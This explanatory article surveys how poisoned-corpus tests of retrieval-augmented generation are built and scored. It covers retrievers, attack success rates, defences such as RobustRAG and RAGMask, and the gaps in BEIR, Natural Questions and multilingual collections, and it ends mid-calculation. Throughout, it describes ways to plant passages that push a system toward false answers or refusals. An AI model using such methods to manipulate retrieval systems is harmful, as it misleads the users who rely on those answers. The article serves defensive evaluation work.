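# Benchmarks for the robustness of retrieval-augmented systems across domains and languages

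## What a poisoned-corpus test measures

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a language model each question together with passages fetched from a collection of documents, called the corpus. Search engines, customer-support tools and research assistants in medicine and law use RAG because operators can update the documents without retraining the model and can trace an answer to its source.

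Many corpora draw on Wikipedia, forums or the open web, where anyone who can publish can add text meant to change a system's answers, an attack called corpus poisoning. In *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) selected 135 works on RAG security published up to April 2026. Of the 64 that mainly present attacks, 42 describe attacks that begin with planted content. In a poisoned-corpus test, an evaluator plants such text, asks the system a fixed set of questions, and counts how often the answers are wrong with and without a defence.

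### From question to answer

A town might run a help page that draws on its own website, the local news and a residents' forum. A visitor asks what time the Riverside pool opens on Sundays.

Well before the query arrives, the software cuts every document into passages. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains that smaller pieces make retrieval more precise and fit within the limited text a model can take in. When the query arrives, a component called the retriever scores the passages and returns the k best, the top-k list, where k is often 5 or 10. Many systems then run a reranker, a slower model that reads the query and each passage together and reorders the list. Finally, the software puts the remaining passages and the question into one prompt, and the language model writes its answer, "8 a.m."

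Splitting documents into passages and reranking them can each stop an attack. Nie and colleagues found that many planted documents that ranked high at retrieval lost most of their effect after reranking, because splitting had broken up the text that mattered and rerankers favour passages that answer the question on their own. They also built an attack that largely survives both steps. A test result therefore applies only to the whole pipeline tested, including its passage length, retriever and reranker.

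A sparse retriever, one of three types of retriever, ranks passages by the words they share with the query. The standard formula, BM25, gives more weight to rare words than to common ones and corrects for passage length. If a query contains "Riverside", "pool" and "Sundays", a sparse retriever will find a page with those words but may miss one headed "swimming baths, weekend hours".

A dense retriever compares meanings, or tries to. One neural network f turns the query q into a vector (a list of numbers), another network g does the same for each passage p, and the score is the inner product of the two:

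similarity(q, p) = f(q) · g(p)

Training a dense retriever moves a question's vector close to those of passages that answer it, so "swimming baths" can match "pool" without a shared word. Attackers can exploit these vectors. In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) planted 50 passages in the corpus of Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine questions. With the dense retriever Contriever, at least one planted passage reached the top 20 for 99.4% of the test queries. When BM25 ranked the passages, none reached the top 20 for any query.

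Sparse retrieval is also vulnerable to poisoning. In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted five passages per query that echoed the query's wording. BM25, a sparse retriever, ranked at least one of them in the top ten for all 300 queries of SciFact, a set of scientific claims. How well a retriever resists poisoning depends on the kind of text the attacker plants.

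A hybrid retriever combines both kinds of ranking. One way is a weighted sum, which Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, writes as

score(q, p) = α · v(q, p) + (1 − α) · b(q, p)

where v is the vector score, b the BM25 score and α a weight between 0 and 1. The software must first rescale both scores to the same range, since BM25 has no upper limit and would otherwise swamp the vector score. Another way ignores the scores and uses only the ranks: each passage earns 1/(60 + rank) from each list, and the totals decide the order. Sung and colleagues tested a hybrid of this second design, with an older technique, latent semantic analysis, in place of a modern dense encoder. Planted passages reached its top ten for every SciFact query and for 91% of the queries in NFCorpus, a medical and nutritional set.

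### What counts as poisoning, and when it succeeds

Corpus poisoning means adding passages to the corpus to change what the system retrieves or answers. The attacker does not change the retriever, the language model or the user's question. This differs from poisoning training data, where the attacker tampers with the examples from which a model learns. Other attacks alter the query or the retriever, but they need a different kind of access, and Xu and colleagues found only five works mainly about them.

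Honest errors are harder to separate from poisoning because the damage can look the same. If the forum still carries last summer's pool hours, the system may repeat them. But nobody wrote that post to rank first for this question or to produce a particular answer. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) note in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that most earlier RAG benchmarks dealt with this natural kind of noise. A good score on stale or sloppy pages is weak evidence that a system can resist text written to target a particular query.

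An attack works only if the retriever returns the poisoned passage and the passage then changes the answer. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) named these the retrieval condition and the generation condition. A forum post claiming that the pool is closed on Sundays has no effect if it ranks 40th and the retriever doesn't return it. Even at rank 1, it may not change the answer if four council pages below it list a Sunday opening time of 8 a.m.

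Under Zou and colleagues' generation condition, the model should give the attacker's answer when the planted passage is its only context, and it will then probably do so when other passages are present. This is a sensible guide, but an attack can succeed without meeting it. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) study planted passages that produce the false answer only in combination with a genuine passage from the corpus. A tester should therefore judge success on the full list of passages that the model receives.

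What the attacker wants can vary, and Zhang and colleagues sort the goals into three:

- **A chosen false answer.** The system tells people who ask about Sunday hours that the pool is closed.
- **Refusal.** The system replies "I don't know" to a question it could have answered. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, showed that a single added document can be enough to block a given query.
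- **Refusal on a trigger phrase.** The system declines every query that contains, say, "Riverside", including queries the attacker never anticipated, and answers the rest normally.

The attacker's goal affects how a tester should read the results. A defence that makes the system decline whenever the passages look doubtful will do well against an attacker who wants false answers, but it may help one who wants refusals.

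### From retrieval benchmark to attack test

An ordinary retrieval benchmark consists of a corpus, a set of queries, and relevance judgments, which are labels for whether a passage answers or bears on a query. SciFact, one of the datasets in the BEIR retrieval collection, has 5,183 documents and 300 test queries with judgments. An evaluator can use the corpus, queries, and judgments to compute how often the retriever finds a relevant passage. The labels are never complete because nobody checks every passage against every query, so a passage without a label may still hold the answer.

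Nothing in this material involves an adversary, and an evaluator has to add five things.

Each query needs a target answer, the specific output the attacker wants. The system should not already give that answer without the attack, and Zhang and colleagues selected their queries by this rule. The test also needs poisoned passages in a stated number and arrangement. In Sung and colleagues' SciFact test, five passages for one query made up 0.10% of the corpus. When they planted five for every query at once, the share was 22.45%, and passages aimed at one query began to appear in the results for others.

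An attacker model is a description of what the attacker knows and can do. Zou and colleagues, for instance, assume an attacker who can add text to the corpus but cannot read it or query the language model. The attacker knows the retriever's parameters in one version but not in another. The test also needs a defence to evaluate and a clean run, in which the same system processes the same queries with no poisoned passages in the corpus.

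Defences fall into two broad categories. Retrieval-stage defences change which passages reach the language model. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues, 2025) describes one called RAGMask, which hides parts of each candidate passage in turn and measures how far the passage's similarity to the query falls. A steep fall suggests that the hidden words are there mainly to raise the passage's ranking, so RAGMask removes them and ranks the passages again. Filters that discard suspicious passages after the first retrieval also belong in this category.

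A generation-stage defence changes how the model uses the retrieved passages without changing which passages it receives. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang et al., 2024) introduced the standard example, RobustRAG. It has the model answer from each passage separately and then aggregates the answers, so that one bad passage cannot affect how the model reads the others. Pathmanathan and colleagues object that this method assumes several retrieved passages can each answer the question alone, and that it needs many model calls per query.

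Which of two defences works better can depend on the attacker's goal. On Natural Questions, Zhang and colleagues found that one attack designed to produce false answers succeeded on 31% of queries against RobustRAG and 57% against InstructRAG, which has the model reason about which passages to trust. One of the attacks designed to make the system refuse to answer succeeded on 53% of queries against RobustRAG and 7% against InstructRAG.

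### Two attack success rates and a clean score

Let n be the number of queries. With the poisoned passages in the corpus, set r(q) = 1 if at least one of them is among the top k results for query q, and a(q) = 1 if the system gives the output the attacker wanted. With the poisoned passages removed, set c(q) = 1 if the system answers q correctly. Each is 0 otherwise. Then:

Retrieval attack success rate = Σ r(q) / n

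Answer attack success rate = Σ a(q) / n

Clean performance = Σ c(q) / n

An evaluator who studies retrieval alone can set c(q) = 1 when a relevant passage is in the top k results, or use a graded measure of ranking quality instead.

The literature uses one name for both attack rates, which makes them easy to confuse. Pathmanathan and colleagues report an "attack success rate" that counts retrievals, while Zou and colleagues report one that counts answers. The two can differ widely. When Zhang and colleagues ran the PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions without access to the retriever, it scored 0.96 out of 1 on their measure of retrieving poisoned text, but the system gave the attacker's answer for only 62% of the queries.

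As defined here, r(q) counts any poisoned passage, including one planted for a different query. In one of Sung and colleagues' NFCorpus tests with latent semantic analysis, this count gave 96.6%, compared with 80.5% when only passages planted for the query being tested were counted. A system also sometimes gives the target answer through a mistake that the poisoning did not cause. *ToxicRAG* (2026) therefore counts a success only if the clean answer did not already adopt the target claim. Any test that includes a clean run can apply the same condition.

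### Ten queries, worked through

Suppose the town tests its help page with ten queries, k = 5 and one poisoned passage per query, and tries a filter that discards suspicious passages. It runs every query four times, once for each combination of clean or poisoned corpus and filter off or on, as Dahal and Xiong recommend. All the figures here are invented. A dagger marks runs in which one of the five passages that reached the model was poisoned.

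| Query | Clean, filter off | Clean, filter on | Poisoned, filter off | Poisoned, filter on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | correct | correct | target † | correct |
| 4 | correct | refusal | target † | refusal |
| 5 | correct | correct | target † | target † |
| 6 | correct | correct | correct † | correct † |
| 7 | correct | correct | correct † | correct |
| 8 | correct | refusal | correct † | target † |
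| 9 | correct | refusal | correct | refusal |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |

With the filter off, poisoned passages reach the retrieved list for eight queries and change the answer to the attacker's target for five, so the retrieval attack success rate is 80% and the answer attack success rate is 50%. The filter lowers these rates to 30% and 20%. Reporting only those reductions would hide the drop in clean performance from 90% to 60%, which occurs because the filter also removes the genuine passages for queries 4, 8 and 9.

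The filter caused a false answer on query 8. With the filter off, the genuine passage outweighed the planted one. With it on, the genuine passage was removed and the planted one stayed. Overall, the filter prevented four target answers and introduced one, but the attack rate shows only the net fall of three.

Dahal and Xiong tested an adapted version of the TrustRAG defence on 100 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document, with one poisoned passage per question. When any answer containing the target text counted as a successful attack, the defence removed 20 successes and introduced 20 others, so the total stayed at 60. They then read the 40 pairs of answers that had changed and confirmed 16 of the removals but only 6 of the introductions. Most of the other 14 new answers mentioned the false claim while questioning or rejecting it.

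Sung and colleagues also found a loss on clean queries when they tried a filter that rejects passages containing nearly all of a query's words. The filter removed every planted passage that repeats the whole query, since the rule fits that attack exactly. But ranking quality on clean queries (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.465 to 0.440 on SciFact and halved from 0.267 to 0.134 on NFCorpus. The drop was probably larger on NFCorpus because its queries have only two or three usable words on average, so many genuine passages contain them all.

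The filter raises the number of correct answers from four to five under attack, but lowers it by three on a clean corpus. If attacked and clean queries both behave like these ten, the filter yields more correct answers overall only when attackers target more than three-quarters of all queries, which would be unusual for a town website. The town might still switch the filter on if telling one family that an open pool is closed does more harm than answering "I don't know" to several others.

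## What Natural Questions, BEIR and multilingual collections cover and omit

Researchers who test attacks and defences seldom write their own questions, because writing them and labelling the answers is slow and expensive. Instead, they take a public collection, keep its questions and plant passages in its corpus. The usual choices are Natural Questions, MS MARCO and BEIR. All three were built to measure reading or searching on text that nobody had tampered with, and some design choices that are harmless for that purpose can raise or lower the results of a poisoning test.

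### Two sets of search-engine questions

Google researchers released Natural Questions in 2019 as a test of reading comprehension. Each example pairs a query typed into Google with one Wikipedia page. According to *Unsupervised Natural Question Answering with a Small Model* (2019), an annotator marks the passage that answers the query, called the long answer, and then any short span inside it that gives the answer. Either can be empty, and if both are, the page does not answer the query. The set has 307,373 training examples, 7,830 for development and 7,842 for testing.

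That task requires no search because each question comes with its page. In *BEIR*, Thakur, Reimers and colleagues (2021) turned it into a retrieval test by cutting the Wikipedia pages into 2,681,468 passages. They kept 3,452 test queries, dropping those with no answer, a table as the answer, or conflicting Wikipedia pages. A Natural Questions corpus of about 2.68 million passages in a poisoning paper is this version.

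To build Microsoft's *MS MARCO*, Bajaj, Campos and colleagues (2016) sampled queries from Bing's logs and kept those that looked like questions. Bing supplied about ten passages for each. Human editors then either wrote an answer using only those passages and marked the ones they had used, or declared the question unanswerable. The collection holds 1,010,916 questions and 8,841,823 passages from about 3.6 million web documents. The paper proposes using it to test whether systems can decide if the passages answer a question, write the answer, and rank passages.

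The MS MARCO corpus is messier than Wikipedia, but it is not a random sample of the web. It contains only passages that Bing returned for these questions, so most of the text Bing ranked poorly had already been filtered out. The labels are also sparse, because editors did not have to mark every useful passage. Bajaj and colleagues warn that other passages in the collection probably answer the same questions.

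### BEIR

BEIR combines 18 English datasets covering nine retrieval tasks, including question answering, fact checking, finding duplicate questions and finding counterarguments. It is designed to test a retriever on data it was not trained on, which is called zero-shot evaluation. Most of the retrievers in the original study were trained on MS MARCO, so Thakur, Reimers and colleagues report results for that dataset alongside the 18 but leave it out of the zero-shot comparison.

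BEIR's datasets are varied by design. Average query length ranges from 3 to 192 words, and the corpora contain between about 3,600 and 15 million documents. Crowd workers labelled some sets, experts labelled others, and online communities supplied the rest. Every dataset comes in the same format.

The main score is nDCG@10, which rewards a retriever for placing relevant passages near the top of its first ten results. With yes-or-no labels, let rel(i) = 1 if the passage at rank i has a relevant label and 0 otherwise. Then:

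DCG@10 = Σ rel(i) / log₂(i + 1), for i = 1 to 10

nDCG@10 = DCG@10 / the highest DCG@10 that any ordering could reach

A relevant passage counts for 1 at rank 1, 0.63 at rank 2 and 0.5 at rank 3. If it is the only relevant passage in the corpus, those are also the nDCG scores.

The datasets that matter most for poisoning tests differ considerably. The figures below come from Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, and the last column gives the average number of documents labelled relevant per query.

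| Dataset | Text | Queries | Documents | Labelled relevant per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | Web passages | 6,980 | 8,841,823 | 1.1 |
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 3,452 | 2,681,468 | 1.2 |
| HotpotQA | Wikipedia | 7,405 | 5,233,329 | 2.0 |
| FEVER | Wikipedia | 6,666 | 5,416,568 | 1.2 |
| SciFact | Scientific papers | 300 | 5,183 | 1.1 |
| FiQA | Investment forum posts | 648 | 57,638 | 2.6 |
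| NFCorpus | Medical documents | 323 | 3,633 | 38.2 |
| TREC-COVID | COVID-19 papers | 50 | 171,332 | 493.5 |
| Touché 2020 | Arguments from debating sites | 49 | 382,545 | 19.0 |

### Collections in other languages

All of BEIR is in English. The largest human-labelled alternative here is *MIRACL* (Zhang, Thakur and colleagues, 2023), which covers 18 languages with about 78,000 queries and 726,000 judgments. For each question, one of 31 hired native speakers read the first 100 words of a random Wikipedia article in their own language and wrote a question that those words raised but did not answer. The annotators then judged the ten passages ranked highest by a combination of three retrievers. *Making a MIRACL* (Zhang, Thakur and colleagues, 2022), an earlier description, lists these as BM25 and two neural models trained on English MS MARCO data.

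In MIRACL, systems search only Wikipedia pages in the query's language, such as Thai pages for a Thai question. The questions in each language are unrelated to those in the others.

MIRACL grew out of *Mr. TyDi* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2021), a collection in eleven languages that was also designed for search within one language. Mr. TyDi has about one label per query, compared with nine in MIRACL. NoMIRACL (*Knowing When You Don't Know*, 2023) reuses the MIRACL corpora to test whether a model can recognise that the retrieved passages do not contain the answer. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2024) reuses MIRACL's development queries and judged passages for RAG, but has no human-written answers.

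Translation is cheaper than hiring annotators. The mMARCO dataset consists of machine translations of MS MARCO's questions and passages into 13 other languages. Zhang, Thakur and colleagues warn that translation leaves artefacts, often called translationese, that a native speaker would not produce. NeuCLIR, a shared task at the annual TREC evaluations, tests cross-lingual retrieval, with queries in English and documents in Chinese, Persian and Russian. The multilingual edition of MTEB, a benchmark for models that turn text into vectors, mostly gathers existing datasets, and its tasks include classification and clustering as well as retrieval.

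| Collection | Languages | Queries | Corpus across languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mr. TyDi | 11 | Native | Separate Wikipedia for each |
| MIRACL | 18 | Native | Separate Wikipedia for each |
| NoMIRACL | 18 | Native | Same corpora as MIRACL |
| mMARCO | 13 besides English | Machine-translated | Same passages, machine-translated |
| NeuCLIR | 3, searched from English | English | Separate documents for each |
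| Multilingual MTEB | Many | Depends on the task | Depends on the task |

The last column limits what a tester can conclude from a difference between languages. Suppose an attack succeeds on 70% of Yoruba queries in MIRACL and 40% of English ones. The gap may come from the language, the size of the corpus or the questions, since all three differ. The English corpus has 32,893,221 passages and the Yoruba one 49,043, so the same five planted passages make up a share about 670 times larger in Yoruba and compete with far fewer genuine passages. mMARCO removes most of these differences by using the same questions and passages in every language, but a poor translation can weaken the planted text or the genuine evidence.

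The relevance labels are also uneven across languages. MIRACL's development set has about ten judgments per query for Arabic but about two for Telugu, and it has only 119 queries for Yoruba. In 2022 the MIRACL team had no plans to release the test labels, so a poisoning test that needs relevance judgments may have little beyond the development set to use in some languages.

### What poisoning papers actually use

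Security researchers have mostly worked in English, often with questions that have short factual answers. The table lists two early attack papers and three from 2025 and 2026.

| Paper | Question sets | Language | Queries | Retriever or defence tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues (2023) | Natural Questions | English | The whole test set | Contriever, BM25 |
| Zou and colleagues (2024) | Natural Questions, HotpotQA, MS MARCO | English | 100 from each set | Two versions of Contriever, ANCE |
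| Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), defence comparison | Natural Questions | English | Those the system did not already answer with the target | RobustRAG, InstructRAG |
| Dahal and Xiong (2026) | HotpotQA | English | 100 | Adapted TrustRAG |
| Sung and colleagues (2026) | SciFact, NFCorpus | English | 300 and 323 | BM25, latent semantic analysis, a hybrid of the two |

These five papers are a small sample of the literature on RAG security, but four of them rely on Wikipedia questions and all five use only English. Only Sung and colleagues use specialist text, but without a modern dense retriever.

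A hundred queries is a reasonable sample for testing whether an attack works at all, since each query may need several calls to a language model, but it is too small to distinguish between two similar defences. If an attack succeeds on 50 of 100 queries, its success rate on the full set could easily be 40% or 60%.

Zou and colleagues chose closed-ended questions, which have one specific answer, because they make the attacker's false answer easy to define and detect. A poisoning test limited to such questions may leave out the most common kind of question in MS MARCO. Bajaj and colleagues ran a classifier over the MS MARCO questions and found that 53% call for a description.

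The choice of retriever can also favour the attack or the defence. In tests by Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, TAS-B, a dense retriever trained on MS MARCO, scores 0.408 on that dataset, compared with 0.228 for BM25. On BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, BM25 leads by 0.465 to 0.383. When a test attacks a retriever on the data it was trained on, genuine passages probably rank higher than they would in a specialist corpus, making it harder for planted passages to outrank them.

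### When the labels miss the evidence

In BEIR's version of Natural Questions, each query has an average of 1.2 passages labelled relevant. The annotators looked for each answer on only one Wikipedia page, so this average does not measure how much evidence the whole corpus contains.

Mr. TyDi has the same weakness. Zhang, Thakur and colleagues give the example of the question "Which is the largest marine animal?" Its labels cover only passages in the top-ranked Wikipedia article, although other articles also contain the answer.

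The true number of correct passages matters in a poisoning test because every genuine passage in the model's context competes with the planted ones. Suppose an evaluator plants five passages for a question with one labelled correct passage. If seven more correct passages are unlabelled, the attack is weaker than it looks, and a defence that seems to withstand five planted passages against one correct passage may only have faced five against eight. Zhang, Xin and colleagues include expanded datasets in their benchmark, RAG Security Bench, to vary the number of correct passages.

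Attack success rates do not depend on relevance labels, because the evaluator planted the poisoned passages and knows where they are. Missing labels do distort the clean score, and therefore the estimate of how much a defence lowers it.

Missing labels can make a harmful filter appear to improve retrieval. In the pool example, suppose the retriever ranks an unlabelled page headed "swimming baths, weekend hours" first and the labelled official timetable third. Both hold the right answer, but only the timetable counts towards nDCG, which is 0.50. If the town then turns on a filter that wrongly deletes the page about the baths, the timetable moves up to rank 2 and the score rises to 0.63. With complete labels, the score would have fallen from 0.92 to 0.39 because the filter removed one of the two relevant pages.

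The opposite error is also possible. If a filter deletes the labelled timetable but leaves the unlabelled page, the measured score drops to zero even though the model can still answer correctly.

Missing labels also lower some retrievers' scores more than others. When annotators choose candidates with the help of existing search methods, anything those methods don't find counts as irrelevant by default. Thakur, Reimers and colleagues examined this on TREC-COVID by counting how many of each retriever's top ten results nobody had judged. The share was 6.4% for BM25, 14.4% for ANCE, a dense retriever, and 31.8% for TAS-B. They then judged 980 of the missing pairs without knowing which system had found them. BM25's score rose from 0.656 to 0.668, while ANCE's, which had been almost the same, rose from 0.654 to 0.735.

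When a test set's relevance labels are incomplete, a tester can misjudge how much retrieval quality they would lose by switching from a dense retriever to a sparse one. For example, replacing ANCE with BM25 to resist attacks on dense vectors appears not to lower the score on the original TREC-COVID labels, but it lowers the score by almost seven points on the fuller labels.

### The case of the debating sites

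Touché 2020, the argument-retrieval set in BEIR, shows how much bad labels and a bad corpus can together distort a result. It has 49 questions on public controversies, such as "Should bottled water be banned?", and 382,545 arguments from debating sites. Each argument's title is a claim, and its body gives supporting reasons. The organisers of the original competition took the top five results from 12 submitted rankings and judged 2,214 documents.

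For years, BM25 beat every neural retriever on Touché 2020, often by a wide margin. Thakur, Kamalloo and colleagues (2024) investigated why in *Systematic Evaluation of Neural Retrieval Models on the Touché 2020 Argument Retrieval*. They found that at least 60% of the top ten results from every retriever they tested, including BM25, had no relevance judgment, and for TAS-B the share was 78%.

About a fifth of the documents in the corpus are very short, and many are not arguments. One is titled "Social Security R.I.B Should be Privatized", and its entire body is "Pass". A dense retriever called DRAGON+ ranked it first because the title nearly repeats a test query. More than half of TAS-B's top ten results were texts of under 20 words that were not labelled relevant, compared with less than 1% for BM25.

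To repair the dataset, Thakur, Kamalloo and colleagues removed the titles and every document whose body had fewer than 20 words. They also hired annotators with debating experience to assess 1,064 of the previously unjudged results, and the annotators judged about 78% of them relevant.

| Retriever | Original nDCG@10 | Cleaned corpus | Cleaned corpus and new judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.367 | 0.467 | 0.785 |
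| DRAGON+ | 0.249 | 0.340 | 0.718 |
| Contriever | 0.205 | 0.303 | 0.650 |
| TAS-B | 0.162 | 0.306 | 0.682 |

BM25 still came first, but flaws in the original data had inflated its lead. It scored more than twice as high as TAS-B before the repairs and only about 15% higher afterwards. TAS-B also overtook Contriever. The new labels are also uncertain, since the annotators agreed only moderately about what counts as a good argument (a kappa of 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement).

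The retrievers are partly at fault. In another test, Thakur, Kamalloo and colleagues appended copies of a document's text to the document and checked whether the longer version scored at least as high. It did more than 99% of the time with BM25, but only 35% with TAS-B. Dense retrievers seem to favour short texts that resemble the query, and attackers could exploit this by supplying such texts.

In a poisoning test on the original Touché data, an attacker could plant short passages that echo the query and push "Pass" and its neighbours out of the top ten. Measured search quality would hardly change, because the displaced passages were not labelled relevant. A defence that deletes very short texts might even raise the score without an attack, as cleaning the dataset did. Its designer could then report that the defence does not reduce search quality, when it had mainly removed uninformative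 entries from a debating site. The same rule could severely damage retrieval in a corpus where short entries carry information, such as a list of opening hours.

### Answers the model already knows

A RAG system can answer correctly without using any retrieved passage, because its language model may have learned the fact in training. This had little effect on Natural Questions in 2019, when GPT-2 answered 4.1% of the questions correctly from memory, according to *Unsupervised Natural Question Answering with a Small Model*. A method that gave the most common answer for each type of question scored 1.0%. Language models are now much larger, and their training text usually includes Wikipedia, so the share they can answer from memory is probably much higher and worth measuring.

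As an invented example, suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without retrieval. An attack with planted passages succeeds on 20% of those and on 70% of the other 40, so the answer attack success rate is (12 + 28) / 100, or 40%. If a hospital used the same model with internal procedures that were not in its training data, and nothing else changed, the rate would be 70%. A Natural Questions result can understate the attack success rate on private documents in the same way.

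A defence can also seem better than it is when the model can answer from memory. If a filter deleted every passage, clean or poisoned, the system would still answer 60 of the 100 questions above correctly and the attack would never succeed. The filter would appear to stop the attack with little loss of accuracy. On the town's help page, the same filter would leave the system unable to answer when the pool opens.

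The remedy is a closed-book run, in which the model answers every query without retrieved passages. The evaluator can then report results separately for questions the model answered correctly in that run and questions it did not. This check differs from the rule that the system must not already give the attacker's target answer. A query can pass that rule because the model has memorised the right answer, and such a query may be among the hardest to attack.

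Closed-book runs matter even more when a test compares languages, because a model has probably learned more of the content of English Wikipedia than of Yoruba Wikipedia. If attacks succeed more often in Yoruba, that difference may be the cause, with the retriever and the defence working equally well in both languages.

### One encyclopaedia, frozen

Five of BEIR's 18 datasets draw their documents from Wikipedia: Natural Questions, HotpotQA, DBPedia, FEVER and Climate-FEVER. The corpora of the last two differ in size by only 25 documents. A paper can therefore test a defence on five BEIR datasets, covering three tasks, using only Wikipedia text. MIRACL and Mr. TyDi also draw all their documents from Wikipedia.

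Wikipedia is unusually tidy because editors enforce a neutral tone, remove obvious rubbish and give articles clear titles. A planted passage with odd or promotional wording probably stands out more there than it would in a residents' forum, where many genuine posts are oddly worded. A filter that looks for unnatural text could therefore do well on all five sets but discard many genuine forum posts.

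The collections are also snapshots. MIRACL uses Wikipedia from early 2019 for eleven of its languages and from March 2022 for the others. TREC-COVID uses research papers as they stood on 16 July 2020. Freezing a corpus lets different teams repeat the same experiment, but the answers to some questions change. If a model correctly names the current holder of an office, its answer will be scored as wrong under an old answer key. An evaluator may then mistakenly attribute the lower score to a defence.

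Real attackers can also choose their timing. They might post a false closing notice an hour after a storm, before the council has published anything, and a frozen corpus does not capture that interval. Frozen corpora also usually lack the information a site operator would use to judge a new document. Thakur, Reimers and colleagues acknowledge that BEIR covers only text and omits signals such as recency, authority and clicks. BEIR therefore cannot test a defence that distrusts new forum accounts, though such a defence may be sensible.

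Another problem is that these benchmarks have been public for years, so their questions, answers and passages may have entered the training data of the models being tested. A University of Waterloo thesis, *Benchmarks, Data, and Evaluation for Robust Retrieval and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argues that scores on static, English-centred benchmarks poorly predict performance elsewhere. It proposes FreshStack, a framework that builds tests from recent technical material.

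### Short answers and missing targets

A program can check a short answer such as "8 a.m." by searching for that string. Even this check can be wrong, because, as Dahal and Xiong found, an answer may quote a false claim only to reject it. Longer answers are harder to check because the harm may be an omission. A poisoned passage could lead a medical assistant to describe a drug correctly but leave out the warning about pregnancy, and a test that searches for one false phrase would record the attack as failed.

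Short answers may also help some defences. RobustRAG, for example, has to combine the separate answers it gets from each passage. This is fairly simple when the answers are opening times, but harder when they explain how to appeal against a parking fine, since each explanation may be correct and mention different steps. A result on Natural Questions gives little idea of how such a method would handle explanations like these.

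BEIR's version of Natural Questions also excludes questions with no answer. This makes sense for a retrieval test, because a query without a relevant passage cannot produce a useful score. But it leaves out a case that matters for poisoning tests. When nothing in the corpus answers a question, the system should say "I don't know", and a single planted passage has no genuine answer to compete with. Testers can find such queries in the original MS MARCO, which includes unanswerable questions, and in NoMIRACL, which was built to test whether systems decline to answer when they should.

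The most obvious omission is attack data, so evaluators have to supply their own target answers and poisoned passages. BEIR's standard format includes judgments about which documents are relevant, but no reference answers. Small choices in writing the attack material can change the result. For example, a false claim that a pool opens at 9 a.m. is more believable than a claim that it opens at 3 a.m. If two papers use the same 100 questions from Natural Questions but different false answers, their attack success rates can't be compared fairly.

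### What BEIR still does well

BEIR's creators built it to find out whether retrievers cope with unfamiliar topics and tasks, and they never claimed that it measures resistance to attack. They also listed many of its limits, including the lack of long documents and of languages other than English. Much of this criticism therefore applies less to the benchmark than to anyone who treats a good BEIR score as a sign of security.

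Neural retrievers beat BM25 by 7 to 18 points on MS MARCO, the dataset most of them were trained on. But Thakur, Reimers and colleagues found that most of the dense retrievers scored below BM25 on average across BEIR's 18 datasets. Adding a reranker to BM25 gave the best overall results, with an improvement on 16 of the 18. Missing judgments probably exaggerate some of these gaps, as TREC-COVID and Touché show, but success on one familiar dataset is still weak evidence of how well a retriever will do on another.

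That warning applies to defences as much as to retrievers. BEIR's common format makes it easy to run the same defence on medical papers, investment posts and news, and researchers have used its separate datasets to test whether an attack built on one works on another. Perhaps its best use in security work is to measure how much a defence reduces search quality in each domain when there is no attack. Tests of this kind showed how much more Sung and colleagues' filter lowers search quality on NFCorpus than on SciFact.

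## Setting how much correct evidence the corpus contains

Evidence density is the number of passages in the corpus that support the correct answer to a query. A town's corpus may give the pool's Sunday hours only in a council timetable, or in the timetable, a news story and six forum posts. A planted notice that the pool is closed competes with one genuine passage in the first case and eight in the second. Most poisoning tests leave this number as it is in the dataset, but RAG Security Bench, published in May 2025, varies it deliberately.

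### How RAG Security Bench adds evidence

Zhang and colleagues took five English question-answering datasets, including Natural Questions, and added a medium and a large expansion of each, for 15 datasets in total. They tested 13 attacks and seven defences on these datasets, with 100 target queries for each category of attack. By default, the language model receives the top five passages.

For the expansions, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote extra passages supporting the correct answer to each target query. The medium version has five per query and the large version has 30. Each added passage begins with the query, which helps it rank highly. Otherwise, many might never have reached the model answering the query.

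The number of planted passages also matters, and it can be worked out from the scores. Zhang and colleagues measure the retrieval of poisoned text with F1, which combines precision (the share of retrieved passages that are poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned passages that the retriever returns). If an attacker plants m passages for a query and t of them reach the top five, then:

precision = t / 5

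recall = t / m

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2t / (5 + m)

Since t cannot exceed 5 or m, F1 reaches 1 only when m and t are both 5. Some attacks scored 1.00, which implies five planted passages per query.

Black-box PoisonedRAG, the version without access to the retriever's parameters, scored 0.96 by this measure on the original Natural Questions. The attack plants five passages per query, so planted passages took about 4.8 of the five places on average, leaving the model almost no genuine text to weigh against them. When the attack failed, the model was probably answering from memory or declining to answer more often than it was relying on the corpus. The original dataset is a reasonable test of what happens when an attacker fills the whole context, but it reveals little about how a model handles disagreement between passages.

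### Natural Questions at three densities

The table gives the answer attack success rates of two attacks with no defence. CorruptRAG-AK plants text that presents the correct answer as out of date. In their introduction, Zhang and colleagues call a different CorruptRAG variant the most persistent attack, so the figures here come from their results table.

| Attack | Original | Medium: 5 passages added per query | Large: 30 passages added per query |
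|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88% | 50% | 20% |

Both attacks succeed less often as the corpus gains correct passages, but PoisonedRAG weakens much faster. CorruptRAG-AK succeeds about 1.4 times as often as PoisonedRAG on the original dataset, 4.5 times as often on the medium version, and nearly seven times as often on the large one, although PoisonedRAG's three successes in 100 are too few to estimate that last ratio precisely. Someone who tested only on the original dataset would conclude that the two attacks pose similar threats.

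Extra passages can lower attack success by pushing planted passages out of the top five, or by leading the model to the correct answer when both kinds appear in the top five.

A rough calculation helps to separate these effects. Suppose the five planted passages and the g added ones are all equally likely to take a place in the top five, and nothing else in the corpus gets in. The chance that exactly t planted passages appear is

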